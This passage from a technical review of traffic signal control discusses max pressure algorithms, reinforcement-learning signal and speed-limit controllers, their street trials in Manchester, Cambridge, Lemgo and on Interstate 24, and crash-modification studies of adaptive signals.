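Bounded queues also don't protect individual drivers from long waits. Liu and Gayah (2022), in *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay*, point out that drivers on an approach with little traffic can wait arbitrarily long because their queue is short. If two cars an hour arrive on a side street and the average queue is one car, the queue is bounded but the average wait is half an hour.

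Liu and Gayah therefore calculated pressure from the delay in the previous time step instead of the number of vehicles. They kept the proof by assuming that every vehicle is either stopped or moving at free-flow speed. In their abstract, they present this as a remedy for the neglected approaches, but they and their co-authors acknowledge in the 2026 review that quiet movements can still have very long delays because the measure ignores earlier waiting. Their later version counts all the delay since a vehicle entered the road, but has no proof. Another remedy is to limit the time between greens for each phase. In simulations by Robbennolt and colleagues, this caused less delay than running max pressure in a fixed phase order.

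### Lost time and turning ratios

The original theorem assumes that changing phase takes no time. In the earlier two-street example, the flow ratios add up to 0.78, which is well within capacity under that assumption, but a 45-second cycle saturates the junction. A max-pressure controller that changes phase that often could let queues grow even though the theorem appears to cover this demand.

Liu and Gayah correct for this by lowering the saturation flow of any phase that would require a change. If a change loses five seconds of a 10-second step, they halve the saturation flow. If east–west already has the green in the example above, the north–south score falls from 55 to 27.5, and the controller keeps east–west green. They use this correction in their simulations but not in their proof. Al Asif and colleagues report that Hsieh and colleagues proved bounded queues for a version that accounts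 for lost time. That version changes phase only when the new phase's pressure exceeds the current one's by a margin that increases with the lost time.

The theorem also assumes that turning ratios are known and do not depend on the signals. Varaiya showed that estimates are good enough if they converge to the true values, but this does not help when drivers keep changing route. Smith and Mounce analysed a network with two signals in which drivers choose the quickest route. Including downstream queues in the pressure increased delay at one junction and did not reduce it at the other. The network is too small to show whether this is common.

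Another idealisation is that each movement has its own queue. Where left-turning and through traffic share a lane, one driver waiting to turn can block everyone behind.

The performance of max pressure also depends on the interval between decisions. Al Asif and colleagues simulated six versions of it on a grid of 64 junctions, with decisions every 6 to 24 seconds and five random seeds for each setting. All six were sensitive to the interval, and the best interval differed substantially between them. A study that runs max pressure at one arbitrary interval may therefore understate its performance.

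### When the road ahead is full

The theorem assumes that every road can hold an unlimited number of vehicles, which is its most serious departure from real streets. Suppose a road has room for 10 vehicles and is full, while 25 more wait at the signal to enter it. The pressure of this movement is 15. Another phase has a pressure of 8 and a clear road ahead. If the saturation flows are equal, the controller gives green to the 25 vehicles, none of which can move. The pressure does not fall, so the controller makes the same choice again. The other queue grows until its pressure exceeds that of the blocked movement, and by then the blocked queue may reach back to the previous junction.

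Dividing each queue by the number of vehicles its road can hold prevents this. If the approach has room for 40 vehicles, the blocked movement's pressure becomes 25/40 − 10/10, which is negative. But one extra car adds 0.1 to the pressure of a road with room for 10 and only 0.025 to that of a road with room for 40, so short roads can get too much green time in light traffic.

Li and Jabari instead weight vehicles by their position, so that a car near the stop line counts for more than one that has just entered the road. They proved that queues at the edge of the network stay bounded even when the roads inside it have limited room. This version had the lowest delay in most of Al Asif and colleagues' tests, but it needs the most data because it depends on how vehicles are spread along each road.

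In severe congestion, any local rule may be able to improve little. Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2022), in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks*, note that max pressure resembles a fixed plan when most queues are full. They simulated a real network of more than 1,500 roads and combined max pressure with perimeter control, which limits the traffic entering a congested district. The combination outperformed either method alone in both moderate and heavy congestion.

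Tsitsokas and colleagues also found that running max pressure only at selected critical junctions worked at least as well as running it at every junction. The 2026 review describes a similar result from another simulation, on a network of 33 junctions. A delay-based version of the rule reduced total travel time by 8.2% when it ran at every junction, but by 10.4% when it ran at only eight well-chosen ones. Decisions that are good for one junction can evidently be bad for its neighbours, even though the max pressure theorem covers the whole network.

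### Pressure as a reward

Two influential learned controllers use pressure as a reward. One is *PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which gives each junction a Q-learning network. The network observes the current phase, the vehicles on each third of every entering lane and the vehicles on the exit lanes. The reward is minus the sum, over all movements, of the absolute difference in vehicle density between the entering lane and the exit lane.

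In *Toward A Thousand Lights*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) simplified the reward for MPLight, one of the controllers in the T-REX tests. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the total queues on the entering and exit lanes. If 12 vehicles are queuing to enter a junction and 4 are queuing beyond it, the reward is −8. The researchers tested MPLight on a simulation of Manhattan with 2,510 signals.

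Both papers argue that max pressure is greedy because it accounts only for the next step, whereas an agent can learn to account for later ones. That is a fair reason to try learning, since the theorem establishes bounded queues, not the shortest delay. Wei and colleagues also claim that an agent with this reward maximises throughput just as max pressure does. But Varaiya's proof relies on the controller choosing the phase with the highest pressure at every step, and a trained network may choose any phase. Its choices are also least reliable when queues are longer than any in training, which is when the proof requires V to fall. Al Asif and colleagues conclude that the guarantee does not automatically apply to learned policies.

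Max pressure uses pressure to compare phases, whereas MPLight's reward penalises imbalance between the queues entering and leaving a junction. The penalty is therefore zero even with 50 vehicles queuing on each side. If 10 vehicles are queuing to enter and 16 are queuing on the roads leaving the junction, an agent can reduce its penalty from 6 to zero by holding traffic until 16 are waiting to enter. This may be useful when the road ahead is nearly full, but otherwise it only adds delay.

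Experimental results conflict on how well the reward works. On a single simulated junction, *LightSim* reports about a third less queuing with a pressure reward than with a queue reward. But in Koohy and colleagues' experiments in Ingolstadt, vehicles waited 275 seconds on average with a pressure reward and 67 seconds with a queue reward. Al Rafi and colleagues trained PressLight and an ordinary Q-network on ten road networks before adding any disturbance. When they ran both in SUMO, PressLight had longer travel times on nine of the ten networks, by less than 10 seconds in each case. These differences show no sign of a general advantage for pressure rewards, but they are weak evidence against them because the researchers used one random seed and did not select the policies purely for speed.

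Learning can also adjust max pressure without replacing it. Wang and colleagues first proved that queues stay bounded under a version that changes phase only when the gain in pressure passes a threshold. They then extended the controller to use vehicle positions and tuned it with PPO. According to the 2026 review, the extended controller reduced total delay by 10% compared with Li and Jabari's rule before tuning and by 44% after. The proof does not cover the extended controller, tuned or untuned. Zhu and Tan (2026) kept the guarantee by letting the learning algorithm change only how the controller combines several measures of pressure.

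### Comparisons with learned controllers

Early studies were hard to compare because each used its own roads, traffic and simulator. RESCO, which Ault and Sharon published in 2021, provided a common set of comparison controllers and SUMO networks, including the Cologne and Ingolstadt networks that T-REX later used. LibSignal, by Mei and colleagues, lets researchers run the same controllers in both SUMO and CityFlow, a faster simulator. Both are still used, and the newer results below build on RESCO.

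Nguyen and colleagues compared max pressure with five learned controllers when they tested their predictive controller in 2026. All the controllers chose a phase every 10 seconds. The table gives average travel times in seconds from the tests with road incidents. These times include waiting to enter the network. The last column shows how many of the 4,240 vehicles never entered.

| Controller | Grid, scenario 1 | Grid, scenario 2 | Grid, scenario 3 (severe) | Ingolstadt | Ingolstadt, never entered |
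|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 292 | 292 | 349 | 333 | 27 |
| Max pressure | 162 | 163 | 282 | 310 | 193 |
| IDQN | 152 | 220 | 573 | 308 | 20 |
| MPLight | 161 | 162 | 233 | 340 | 162 |
| IPPO | 160 | 168 | 341 | 323 | 25 |
| FMA2C | 214 | 215 | 277 | 313 | 29 |
| CoSLight | 190 | 191 | 265 | 477 | 44 |

On the grid, IDQN's average travel time was 6% to 9% shorter than max pressure's in three of the five scenarios, including the first, but twice as long in the severe scenario. MPLight was the only learned controller with a shorter travel time than max pressure when averaged over all five scenarios, at 177 seconds against 188. Nearly all of that advantage came from the severe scenario.

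In Ingolstadt, IDQN's lead of less than two seconds is negligible, but IDQN let far more vehicles into the network. When Nguyen and colleagues included the vehicles queuing behind the short lanes in the pressure calculation, the number of vehicles that never entered the network fell from 193 to 15. Average travel time fell to 268 seconds, 40 seconds less than under the best of the five learned controllers, although those controllers did not receive the additional counts. Better detection therefore made more difference than replacing max pressure with any of these learned policies.

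The earlier T-REX tests produced very different results on the same 21-signal network. With incidents, travel time averaged 551 seconds under max pressure and 263 under IDQN. The two studies used different incidents and defined travel time differently, but max pressure probably also did poorly in T-REX because of how the researchers set it up.

Learning has a clearer advantage on some simpler tests. On *LightSim*'s single junction, a Q-learning network scored −5.2 per step, compared with −13.9 for fixed timing and −24.6 for max pressure with a five-second minimum green. The short minimum may have made max pressure change phases too often. The junction was also easy to control. Average delay was 0 seconds with Q-learning, 0.67 with fixed timing and 1.09 with max pressure, so the gap in scores corresponds to about one second per vehicle. Yan and colleagues have stronger evidence for learning,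 because they retuned max pressure for every test and their agent could still improve travel time by more than 20% at moderate demand.

### How much depends on the seed

Max pressure is not trained, so its results vary only with the traffic. A learned controller's results also depend on the random seed used in training, and many comparisons do not measure that variation. Nguyen and colleagues tested one trained policy per method in 25 runs on each network, so their margins of error cover only variation between test runs. They also trained each learned controller with and without incidents and reported whichever version did better in the tests, which favours the learned controllers. Al Rafi and colleagues used a single seed throughout, and the ± in their results is the spread over the five best checkpoints of one run.

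When researchers have repeated the training, the spread in results has ranged from modest to very large. *LightSim*'s Q-learning score had a standard deviation of 0.79 over five seeds, about 15% of its average and far less than the gap between its score and that of fixed timing. Koohy and colleagues' pressure agents had a standard error of 30 seconds over 20 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 134 seconds around an average of 275. Across three seeds of Jacob and colleagues' language-model controller, the longest travel time was more than one and a half times the shortest, and the longest average queue was nearly twice the shortest, although they describe the travel times as falling "within a narrow band".

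If two learned controllers each have a standard deviation of 15% between training runs, and researchers train each with five seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 9.5%. A ranking based on a 10% lead could therefore easily be due to chance. The same lead would be even less informative with one seed each.

### Tests on real streets

Field tests of max pressure are few and small. At one junction in Jerusalem, Mercader and colleagues ran a version that measured travel times instead of queues. It kept a fixed cycle and phase order and divided the green time in proportion to pressure. Travel time fell by about 4% compared with earlier fixed-time operation.

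Dixit and colleagues tested a related controller at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, using crowdsourced delay data to avoid the cost of roadside detectors. For each phase, the program divided each movement's delay by its saturation flow and took the largest result. It divided the green time among the phases in proportion to these results and kept the original cycle length and phase order. The largest reduction in delay on any approach ranged from 12% to 30% compared with fixed-time control, so the average reduction was presumably smaller. The controller ignored downstream queues, so its "pressure" lacks the comparison of upstream and downstream queues on which Varaiya's proof depends.

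Zoabi and Haddad (2025) compared max pressure with a harder baseline, the existing actuated controller at a T-junction in Nesher, Israel. Their version calculated pressure from the delay in each lane and kept the junction's phase order, minimum green times and coordination with other signals. They reported shorter queues than under actuated control.

All three controllers kept a fixed phase order, whereas the original rule can choose any phase at each step, and none has a proof of maximum stability. The tests are evidence that timing signals by pressure can work with ordinary signal equipment. A street test of the theorem's main prediction would need a network of junctions running close to capacity for long enough to see whether the queues keep growing.

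## Learned controllers on real roads: Salford, Cambridge, Lemgo and Interstate 24

Learned signal controllers have had about as few street trials as max pressure. VivaCity, the sensor company that took part in the Manchester reward experiments, has run learned control at junctions in Greater Manchester and Cambridge, but most of the public information comes from the company. A German team built an unusually realistic simulator to prepare for a street test in Lemgo. The most complete record of learned control on a public road comes from a motorway near Nashville, where the agents set speed limits instead of signals.

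### Salford: one junction, then five

VivaCity's agent first controlled a real junction in January 2020, on Manchester's Inner Ring Road at the border with Salford. Two adjacent junctions were added in mid-2020, according to *Vivacity demos AI junction control* (Dron, 2021). VivaCity worked with Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), the local transport authority.

VivaCity calibrates a traffic simulation with data from its camera sensors, trains the agent in that simulation, and runs the agent on the street with live data from the same sensors. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the company's own 2021 account in Highways News, calls the method reinforcement learning but does not name the algorithm or the reward. The final report of a later project, published by the British telecoms innovation network UKTIN (2023), also describes real-time control by reinforcement learning.

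The first three junctions ran independently. In 2021 a single agent took over five junctions along the ring road, an arrangement VivaCity compared to a SCOOT region. This was not multi-agent learning in the usual sense, because no neighbouring agent was learning at the same time.

VivaCity's staff had to watch the early trials constantly. To let the controller run unattended, the company added alerts for technical faults and poor performance. It then adjusted the alert thresholds and the agent's settings until it was confident the alerts would catch any problem. By September 2021, an agent was running without a human monitor from 7 am to 7 pm at the junction of Trinity Way and Great Ducie Street, in a test that compared it with the existing controller. The alerts call in a person but do not block a bad decision, so they do not replace a safety guard. VivaCity's account does not include how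 often the alerts went off or what the signal did until someone responded.

### Where the 23% comes from

VivaCity (2022) reported that the average journey through one junction took 55 seconds under the existing controller (103,525 journeys) and 43 seconds under the agent (57,660 journeys), and described this as a 23% reduction. Future Transport-News' *Vivacity's Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals* calls the 23% figure an average, while *Smart Junctions 5G*, a magazine report on a later stage of the project, says "up to 23 per cent".

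VivaCity did not say in its announcement whether traffic was equally heavy in the two sets of journeys. Near capacity, a small difference in volume would be enough to produce the whole result. At the signal used earlier to illustrate delay, a fall from 855 to 765 vehicles an hour cuts average delay by 12 seconds with no change in the timing. Volumes also varied more than usual during the trials. David Watts, an engineer at TfGM, told Searles, a journalist at *CiTTi* magazine, that the pandemic had limited the opportunities for comparison, although it also showed how the agent responded to very large changes in traffic. If VivaCity alternated the controllers between similar days, the volumes may have matched well, but only hourly counts for each controller could confirm this.

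The large number of journeys does not make the result precise either, because journeys on the same day share the same weather, roadworks and queues. The number of days matters more. Sensors that timed every vehicle at a junction serving 2,000 vehicles an hour would record 57,660 journeys in less than three 12-hour days.

A result from one junction also leaves out what happened at the next. Alsaqabi warns that releasing vehicles faster at one signal can simply add to the queue at the next.

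The existing controller's calibration may also have been out of date. Watts described the trial area as one of Greater Manchester's larger SCOOT regions, and VivaCity says that SCOOT often loses up to 30% of its performance over time because many authorities cannot afford to recalibrate it. If SCOOT's performance at this junction had fallen that much, recalibrating it might have saved as much time as installing the agent. VivaCity said at the time that it planned an independent evaluation of its performance.

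The project's next stage moved to the A6, a congested route into the city, with nine junctions and 57 sensors. It ran from September 2020 to July 2022, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Smart junctions 5G project cuts congestion and emissions in Manchester*. The sensors identified road users on site and sent the data to a cloud-based agent, which sent its decision back to the signal cabinet, so control depended on the connection. VivaCity had found in other trials that public mobile networks became congested at peak times, when the agent most needed current data, and Transport for Greater Manchester's *Smart Junctions* notes that fibre-optic links to every signal can be prohibitively expensive. The partners therefore built a private 5G network. *Smart Junctions 5G* repeats the 23% figure but gives no separate result for the nine junctions.

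### Cambridge: a better-prepared rival

The Cambridge trial compared the agent with a controller that, according to VivaCity, engineers had recently recalibrated. The Greater Cambridge Partnership, a group of local councils and other bodies, approved the trial in December 2020. Highways News' *New smart signal solution being trialled in Cambridge* lists four junctions, three around Hills Road and one, known as Robin Hood corner, on the edge of the city. The Hills Road area ran under SCOOT and Robin Hood under MOVA, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021*.

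In a later summary, VivaCity puts the reduction in journey time at 1%. When the agent gave priority to pedestrians, using sensors to detect how many were waiting, their waiting time fell by 30%. Connecting Cambridgeshire, the local councils' digital programme, says that the agent managed vehicle congestion as well as the existing MOVA system. In the same article, VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, says that journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a recalibrated MOVA8, a recent version of MOVA, and that AI can detect pedestrians and cyclists better than conventional methods.

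Cambridge's 1% gain over a recalibrated controller is compatible with Salford's 23% gain over one in unknown condition. The junctions and traffic also differed, so the two results do not show how much of the Salford gain came from a weak baseline. Cambridge is still the better guide for a city with well-maintained signals. The benefit to pedestrians may come more from detection and policy than from learning, because a conventional controller with the same sensors and the same priority for crowds could also shorten their wait. The summary does not report how much longer drivers waited.

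VivaCity says an external party evaluated the agent against a recently validated MOVA8, but the findings it lists are about the sensors, which were as accurate as detectors buried in the road, both day and night. The councils also planned to measure cyclists' waiting times and bus journey times, and expected a final report in June 2022. Only summaries appear to be public, and they don't include margins of error or results for each junction.

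It is also unclear whether any of these agents still control signals. VivaCity's *Smart Junctions Early Adopter Programme* describes Smart Junctions as the predecessor of a newer range called Smart Signal Control. ITS UK's *VivaCity launches new AI signal control technology to optimise travel network performance* reports that one product in that range, used at 25 sites in Leeds, feeds sensor data into a city's existing control system. It improves detection without replacing the controller. A newer scheme in Greater Manchester has fitted sensors at 12 junctions in Hindley and Chorlton, but ITS UK's *Greater Manchester 5G Smart Decarbonisation Network* describes simulation and analysis there, not learned control.

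### Lemgo: training under the street's own rules

*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes preparations for a street test in Lemgo, a medium-sized German town. The team built LemgoRL, a SUMO model of one congested junction with cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Traffic volumes come from counts of each group over 70 minutes of an afternoon peak, and random variation makes each simulated peak slightly different.

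The most useful part of the design is the logic unit between the agent and the lights. Traffic engineers wrote it in LISA, a commercial program that can also run real signals. Every second, the agent requests one of seven phases, and the logic unit either starts a change to that phase or keeps the current one. For example, it rejects any request that would end a pedestrian green before people have had time to cross. When it changes phase, it inserts the necessary clearance times, including a stage with every light red. One protected left turn can start only after oncoming traffic has had several seconds to clear.

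The agent therefore trains under the same rules it would face on the street. A request may go unfulfilled for many seconds, so the agent also observes which phase it has been requesting and for how long. Its reward penalises queues, the waiting time of the first vehicle in each lane and, with a quarter of the weight, the waiting time of the first pedestrian at each crossing.

Müller and colleagues trained PPO agents with 20 combinations of settings and tested the best in 20 simulated peaks:

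| Controller | Average queue (m) | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random green times | 88.2 | 166.7 | 124.6 | 7.5 |
| Fixed plan in use at that hour | 78.5 | 96.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Longest queue first | 74.5 | 63.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| PPO agent | 57.9 | 37.9 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

The waits are components of the reward, so they are probably those of the first vehicle or pedestrian in line, not those of the average traveller. The agent did much better on the measures it was trained to improve, but vehicles moved 9% faster under the fixed plan. The comparison did not include an actuated controller, although the paper says most signals respond to traffic.

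Fraunhofer, the German research organisation that led the project, later reported a 10–15% improvement in traffic flow, also in simulation. It announced that the agent would start running at the real junction "over the coming months", with the project due to end in summer 2022. The junction needed cameras and radar because its existing detectors could not measure everything the agent observes. Müller expected to have to adjust the agent because the simulated traffic did not exactly match real traffic. No results from the real junction appear to have been published. Fraunhofer also called the team the first in the world to test deep reinforcement learning at real traffic lights, but VivaCity's agent had been running near Salford since January 2020.

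### Interstate 24: 67 agents that set speed limits

Interstate 24 near Nashville carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every morning. Variable speed limit signs can slow drivers before they reach a queue. On 8 March 2024, a team led by Vanderbilt University began using a learned policy to control the signs on 67 overhead gantries (34 westbound and 33 eastbound) along 17 miles of the road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail.

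Each gantry has an agent, and all the agents use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, an agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It observes the speed and density of traffic at its own radar sensor and at the next one upstream, and the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. The agents decide in order, starting from the downstream end, so a low limit at a queue can spread back towards approaching drivers in steps.

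The team trained the policy with MAPPO, using eight simulated agents on seven miles of road. In each two-hour run, heavy traffic built up a queue at a merging slip road, then traffic volume halved. The reward penalised high speed limits in congested traffic, encouraged gradual reductions before a queue, and favoured high limits when the road was clear. The simulation assumed that only 5% of drivers obeyed the signs, but those drivers also slowed the traffic behind them.

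After tests in a longer simulation, the policy received live road data for about two months without controlling the signs. The team tests updates in a similar way, running them on live data for about a month before the state transport department does its acceptance checks. It had released 16 versions of the software by December 2024.

### Action masking and three guards

US standards allow the limit to fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next in a sequence that slows traffic. The reward encourages compliance but cannot guarantee it. The program therefore uses action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. If the next sign downstream shows 40, the agent can choose 30, 40 or 50, but not 60 or 70. The program applies the mask on the road and in simulated tests, but did not use it during training.

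Three safety guards then check the choice. The first is speed matching, because the operators want to be able to explain each limit to drivers and so keep it close to the actual traffic speed. Let f(v) be the measured speed v rounded up to the next multiple of 10. If the policy chooses 30, the guard posts

max(30, min(limit at the next sign downstream + 10, f(v)))

up to a maximum of 70. For example, if traffic is moving at 43 mph and the next sign shows 30, f(v) is 50, but the guard posts 40 to avoid too large a drop. If the policy chooses 70 on a crowded road, the guard posts f(v) within the range of 30 to 70. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass through unchanged.

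The second guard keeps the posted limit at or below the maximum for each stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places and can be lower during roadworks. The third removes a "bounce", in which a single sign shows a higher limit than the signs on either side, as in 30, 60, 50. In the 2025 paper, the guard replaces the middle value with the higher of its neighbours, which gives 30, 50, 50. The 2024 paper uses the lower neighbour, which gives 30, 30, 50. The team has released the deployed code, which should show which rule was used. The traffic centre's software also checks every limit before posting it.

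From March to September 2024, the system made about 35 million decisions during 28 million trips. This table covers the signs with a normal maximum of 70 mph and shows the percentage of decisions that each part of the program determined:

| Signs and time | Policy's choice posted | Speed matching | Bounce removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Westbound, morning peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
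| Eastbound, all day | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 1.8 |

The widely quoted 98% is the westbound figure for the whole day, which includes many hours of free-flowing traffic when 70 mph is the obvious choice. In the eastbound afternoon peak, when a good choice matters more, the guards replaced more than one decision in eight. They intervened mostly where traffic passed from one congested stretch to another or began to clear, while the policy's choices usually stood on the approach to a queue.

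With the slower stretches included, the program posted the policy's choice 81.3% of the time westbound and 87.4% eastbound. Most of the difference is harmless, because the shared policy chooses 70 on an empty road and the guard reduces it to the local maximum. But all these figures count a masked choice as the policy's own, and the papers do not report how often the mask removed the choice the policy would otherwise have made. The figures also measure only whether a limit was acceptable, not whether it was the best one.

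### The learned policy against the earlier algorithm

Before the learned policy took over, a rule-based algorithm set the limits from measured traffic speeds. Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the latest version of that algorithm on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Both received the same radar data, but only the learned policy controlled the signs.

The researchers judged the warnings on a 4.2-mile section where 276 cameras track individual vehicles, using the camera data to reconstruct the speeds drivers would encounter in each lane. If traffic between two signs fell below 30 mph, the upstream sign should have shown 30 as the driver passed it. The learned policy did this 88.6% of the time and the older algorithm 74.4%. False warnings, in which traffic ahead never slowed to within 10 mph of the posted 30, made up 1.6% and 1.7% of their warnings, respectively.

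The learned policy was therefore better at warning of slow traffic, without posting more false alarms. The test cannot show which algorithm leads to less congestion, because drivers never saw the older algorithm's limits. It also covers only seven westbound signs in the morning peak and leaves out the eastbound afternoon peak, when the guards intervened most. The crash counts cannot be used to compare the two algorithms either, because they combine periods under both.

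The researchers also identified 546 cases of unusual congestion caused by crashes and other incidents between January and June 2024. The learned policy responded in less than a minute on average, and the older algorithm in 2.15 minutes. The traffic centre's records began more than nine minutes after the congestion did. Some of the centre's staff now treat an unexpected change in the speed limits as a sign of a possible incident.

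The choice of sensor affected both the control and its evaluation. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the learned policy with the same radar data it used for control, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%, but the true rate was 88.6%. The radar readings averaged speeds across lanes and over 90 seconds, which can mask a brief slowdown in both control and evaluation. Giving the same policy detailed camera data instead raised its true success rate to 94.0%.

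### Other AI-timed signals since 2025

San Anselmo, California, has used an AI-based controller since August 2025 at the Hub, the busiest junction in Marin County. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic there fell by about 30%. The system tracks road users in three dimensions, runs up to ten live traffic simulations a second, and chooses the best timing from a set of allowed plans. This design is closer to the predictive controller that Nguyen and colleagues tested in simulation than to a policy learned by trial and error. The summary does not mention reinforcement learning, describe the previous controller, or compare traffic volumes before and after the change.

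Beijing has larger deployments. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports on 19 junctions in Haidian district, where a system generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and can lengthen a green by up to 15 seconds. Average speed rose by about 21% at 13 of these junctions. The article contrasts the system with fixed timing, which is a weak baseline. In Chaoyang district, 62 junctions use a system with five "agents", according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). These agents divide up coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation, so they are not separate learners at each junction. Average delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15%. Neither article says that the systems use reinforcement learning.

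### Correcting the simulator

New learned controllers still rarely run outside simulation. Alsaqabi's 2026 controller, for example, has run only at one simulated junction. Kwesiga and colleagues say the remaining obstacles to field use include simplified signal timings, too little testing under varied demand, and slow training.

The Interstate 24 team measured how much its simulator differed from real traffic. It took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulations and each of ten real peak periods, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between every pair of sets, which is the average distance the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The real peak periods varied more than the simulations, which closely resembled one another. The difference between simulated and real data was larger than the differences within either group.

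The policy still gave good warnings on the road, which is encouraging, but its task probably transfers more easily than signal control does. A speed-limit agent mainly has to detect slow traffic and lower the limit in steps, while a signal agent's performance also depends on how quickly a queue moves off when the light turns green.

Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, propose correcting such errors during training with two neural networks for each junction. The first learns from real data to predict the result of an action. The second learns from simulated data which action would produce that result in the simulator. The program then carries out that action instead of the one the agent chose.

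Suppose a green light would cut a queue from eight vehicles to six on an icy road, but to three in the simulator. The first network predicts six, and the second tries to select an action that leaves six in the simulator. The agent then learns that its original choice leads to a queue of six. The correction is approximate, because an agent that can choose only among phases may have no action that leaves exactly six.

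With several junctions, the traffic at each one also depends on what its neighbours do. Turnau and colleagues therefore include the neighbours' observations and actions in both networks. But each correction assumes that the neighbours keep their original actions, and this assumption fails if the program also replaces one of those actions. The researchers tried correcting neighbouring junctions in alternate rounds of training, and correcting each junction at random with a probability of one divided by the number of junctions. The random version usually had slightly shorter travel times.

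Their "real" road was a second simulator. They trained in CityFlow and tested in SUMO, where they imitated rain and snow by making vehicles accelerate and brake more gently and start more slowly. The table gives average travel times in seconds, with the random version in the last column:

| Network and weather | Uncorrected, in CityFlow | Uncorrected, in SUMO | Corrected without neighbours' data | Corrected with neighbours' data |
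|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junctions, rain | 121 | 310 | 277 | 263 |
| 16 junctions, rain | 327 | 486 | 477 | 467 |
| 3 junctions, snow | 121 | 473 | 463 | 456 |
| 16 junctions, snow | 327 | 593 | 573 | 566 |

The full method closed 25% of the gap in the first case and 5% to 12% in the others. It could not have closed the whole gap, because no controller can make vehicles accelerate on ice as they do on a dry road. Training a policy directly in the altered SUMO would show how much of the gap was avoidable.

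The corrected results are also somewhat optimistic because, in each of six training runs, the researchers picked the best of 300 rounds by its travel time in SUMO, whereas they chose the uncorrected policy by its performance in CityFlow. A city could choose the same way only by trying hundreds of versions of the controller on its drivers. But it could let a policy make decisions from live data without controlling the lights, as the Interstate 24 team did with its signs. This would reveal faulty inputs and forbidden choices, but not how queues would develop under the policy's timings.

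## Crash records and safeguards at adaptive signals

Running a policy on live data without controlling the lights cannot show how drivers would react to it or whether there would be more crashes. The crash evidence comes from older adaptive systems, which set their timings with traffic models, optimisation or fixed rules, and none of the studies below evaluated a learned controller. They are still relevant because a learned controller would also change its timings from one cycle to the next, but they do not show that it would be as safe as the older systems.

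### Regression to the mean

A single junction has few crashes, so its yearly total varies widely by chance. Authorities often improve a junction after a bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. This effect, regression to the mean, can make a useless change look beneficial. The Federal Highway Administration's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021) cites some results that this effect could easily have exaggerated. One is a 35% fall in crashes at a junction in Zagreb, based on a single year's data. Another is a fall of 15% to 30% that the maker of InSync, an American adaptive system, reported without a margin of error.

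The usual correction is the empirical Bayes method, which combines a junction's own record with the number of crashes predicted for similar junctions with the same traffic:

expected = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted)

The constant k measures how much similar junctions differ from one another. When k is large, the prediction is a poor guide to any particular junction and gets little weight. *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Fontaine, Ma and Hu, 2015) used a k of about 0.57 for four-armed urban junctions in eastern Virginia.

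Suppose such a junction has 10 crashes in the year before a new system and 8 in the year after, an apparent fall of 20%. If the prediction is 4 crashes a year, w is 0.30 and the expected number is 0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 10, or about 8.2. The junction therefore had only about 2% fewer crashes than expected. If it had averaged 10 crashes a year for five years, the expected number would be 9.5 a year, because five years of high counts are much less likely to be due to chance than one.

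Researchers adjust the expected number of crashes for changes in traffic, add it up over all sites, and compare the total with the number of crashes that occurred. The ratio of observed to expected crashes is called a crash modification factor. A factor of 0.83 means 17% fewer crashes than expected.

### Results from four states

Fontaine and colleagues studied 47 junctions on ten Virginia roads where the state switched on InSync in 2011 and 2012, using crash data from five years before the switch and one or two years after. Ma, Fontaine and colleagues (2015) give an injury factor from the same analysis in *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System*.

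FHWA later studied 68 junctions on the same ten roads, using data from 2006 to 2013. It also studied 45 InSync junctions in Florida, where the system started in 2014 or 2015, and 25 junctions in Tyler, Texas, that got a system called ACS Lite in 2012. *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell, 2020) applied the empirical Bayes method to junctions across Pennsylvania. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result at the 95% level.

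| State and study | All crashes | Fatal and injury | Angle | Rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Fontaine and colleagues | 0.83* | 0.92 | – | – |
| Virginia, FHWA | 0.87 | 0.64* | 0.60* | 1.02 |
| Florida, FHWA | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| Texas, FHWA | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.56* |
| Pennsylvania, Tang and colleagues | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.99 |

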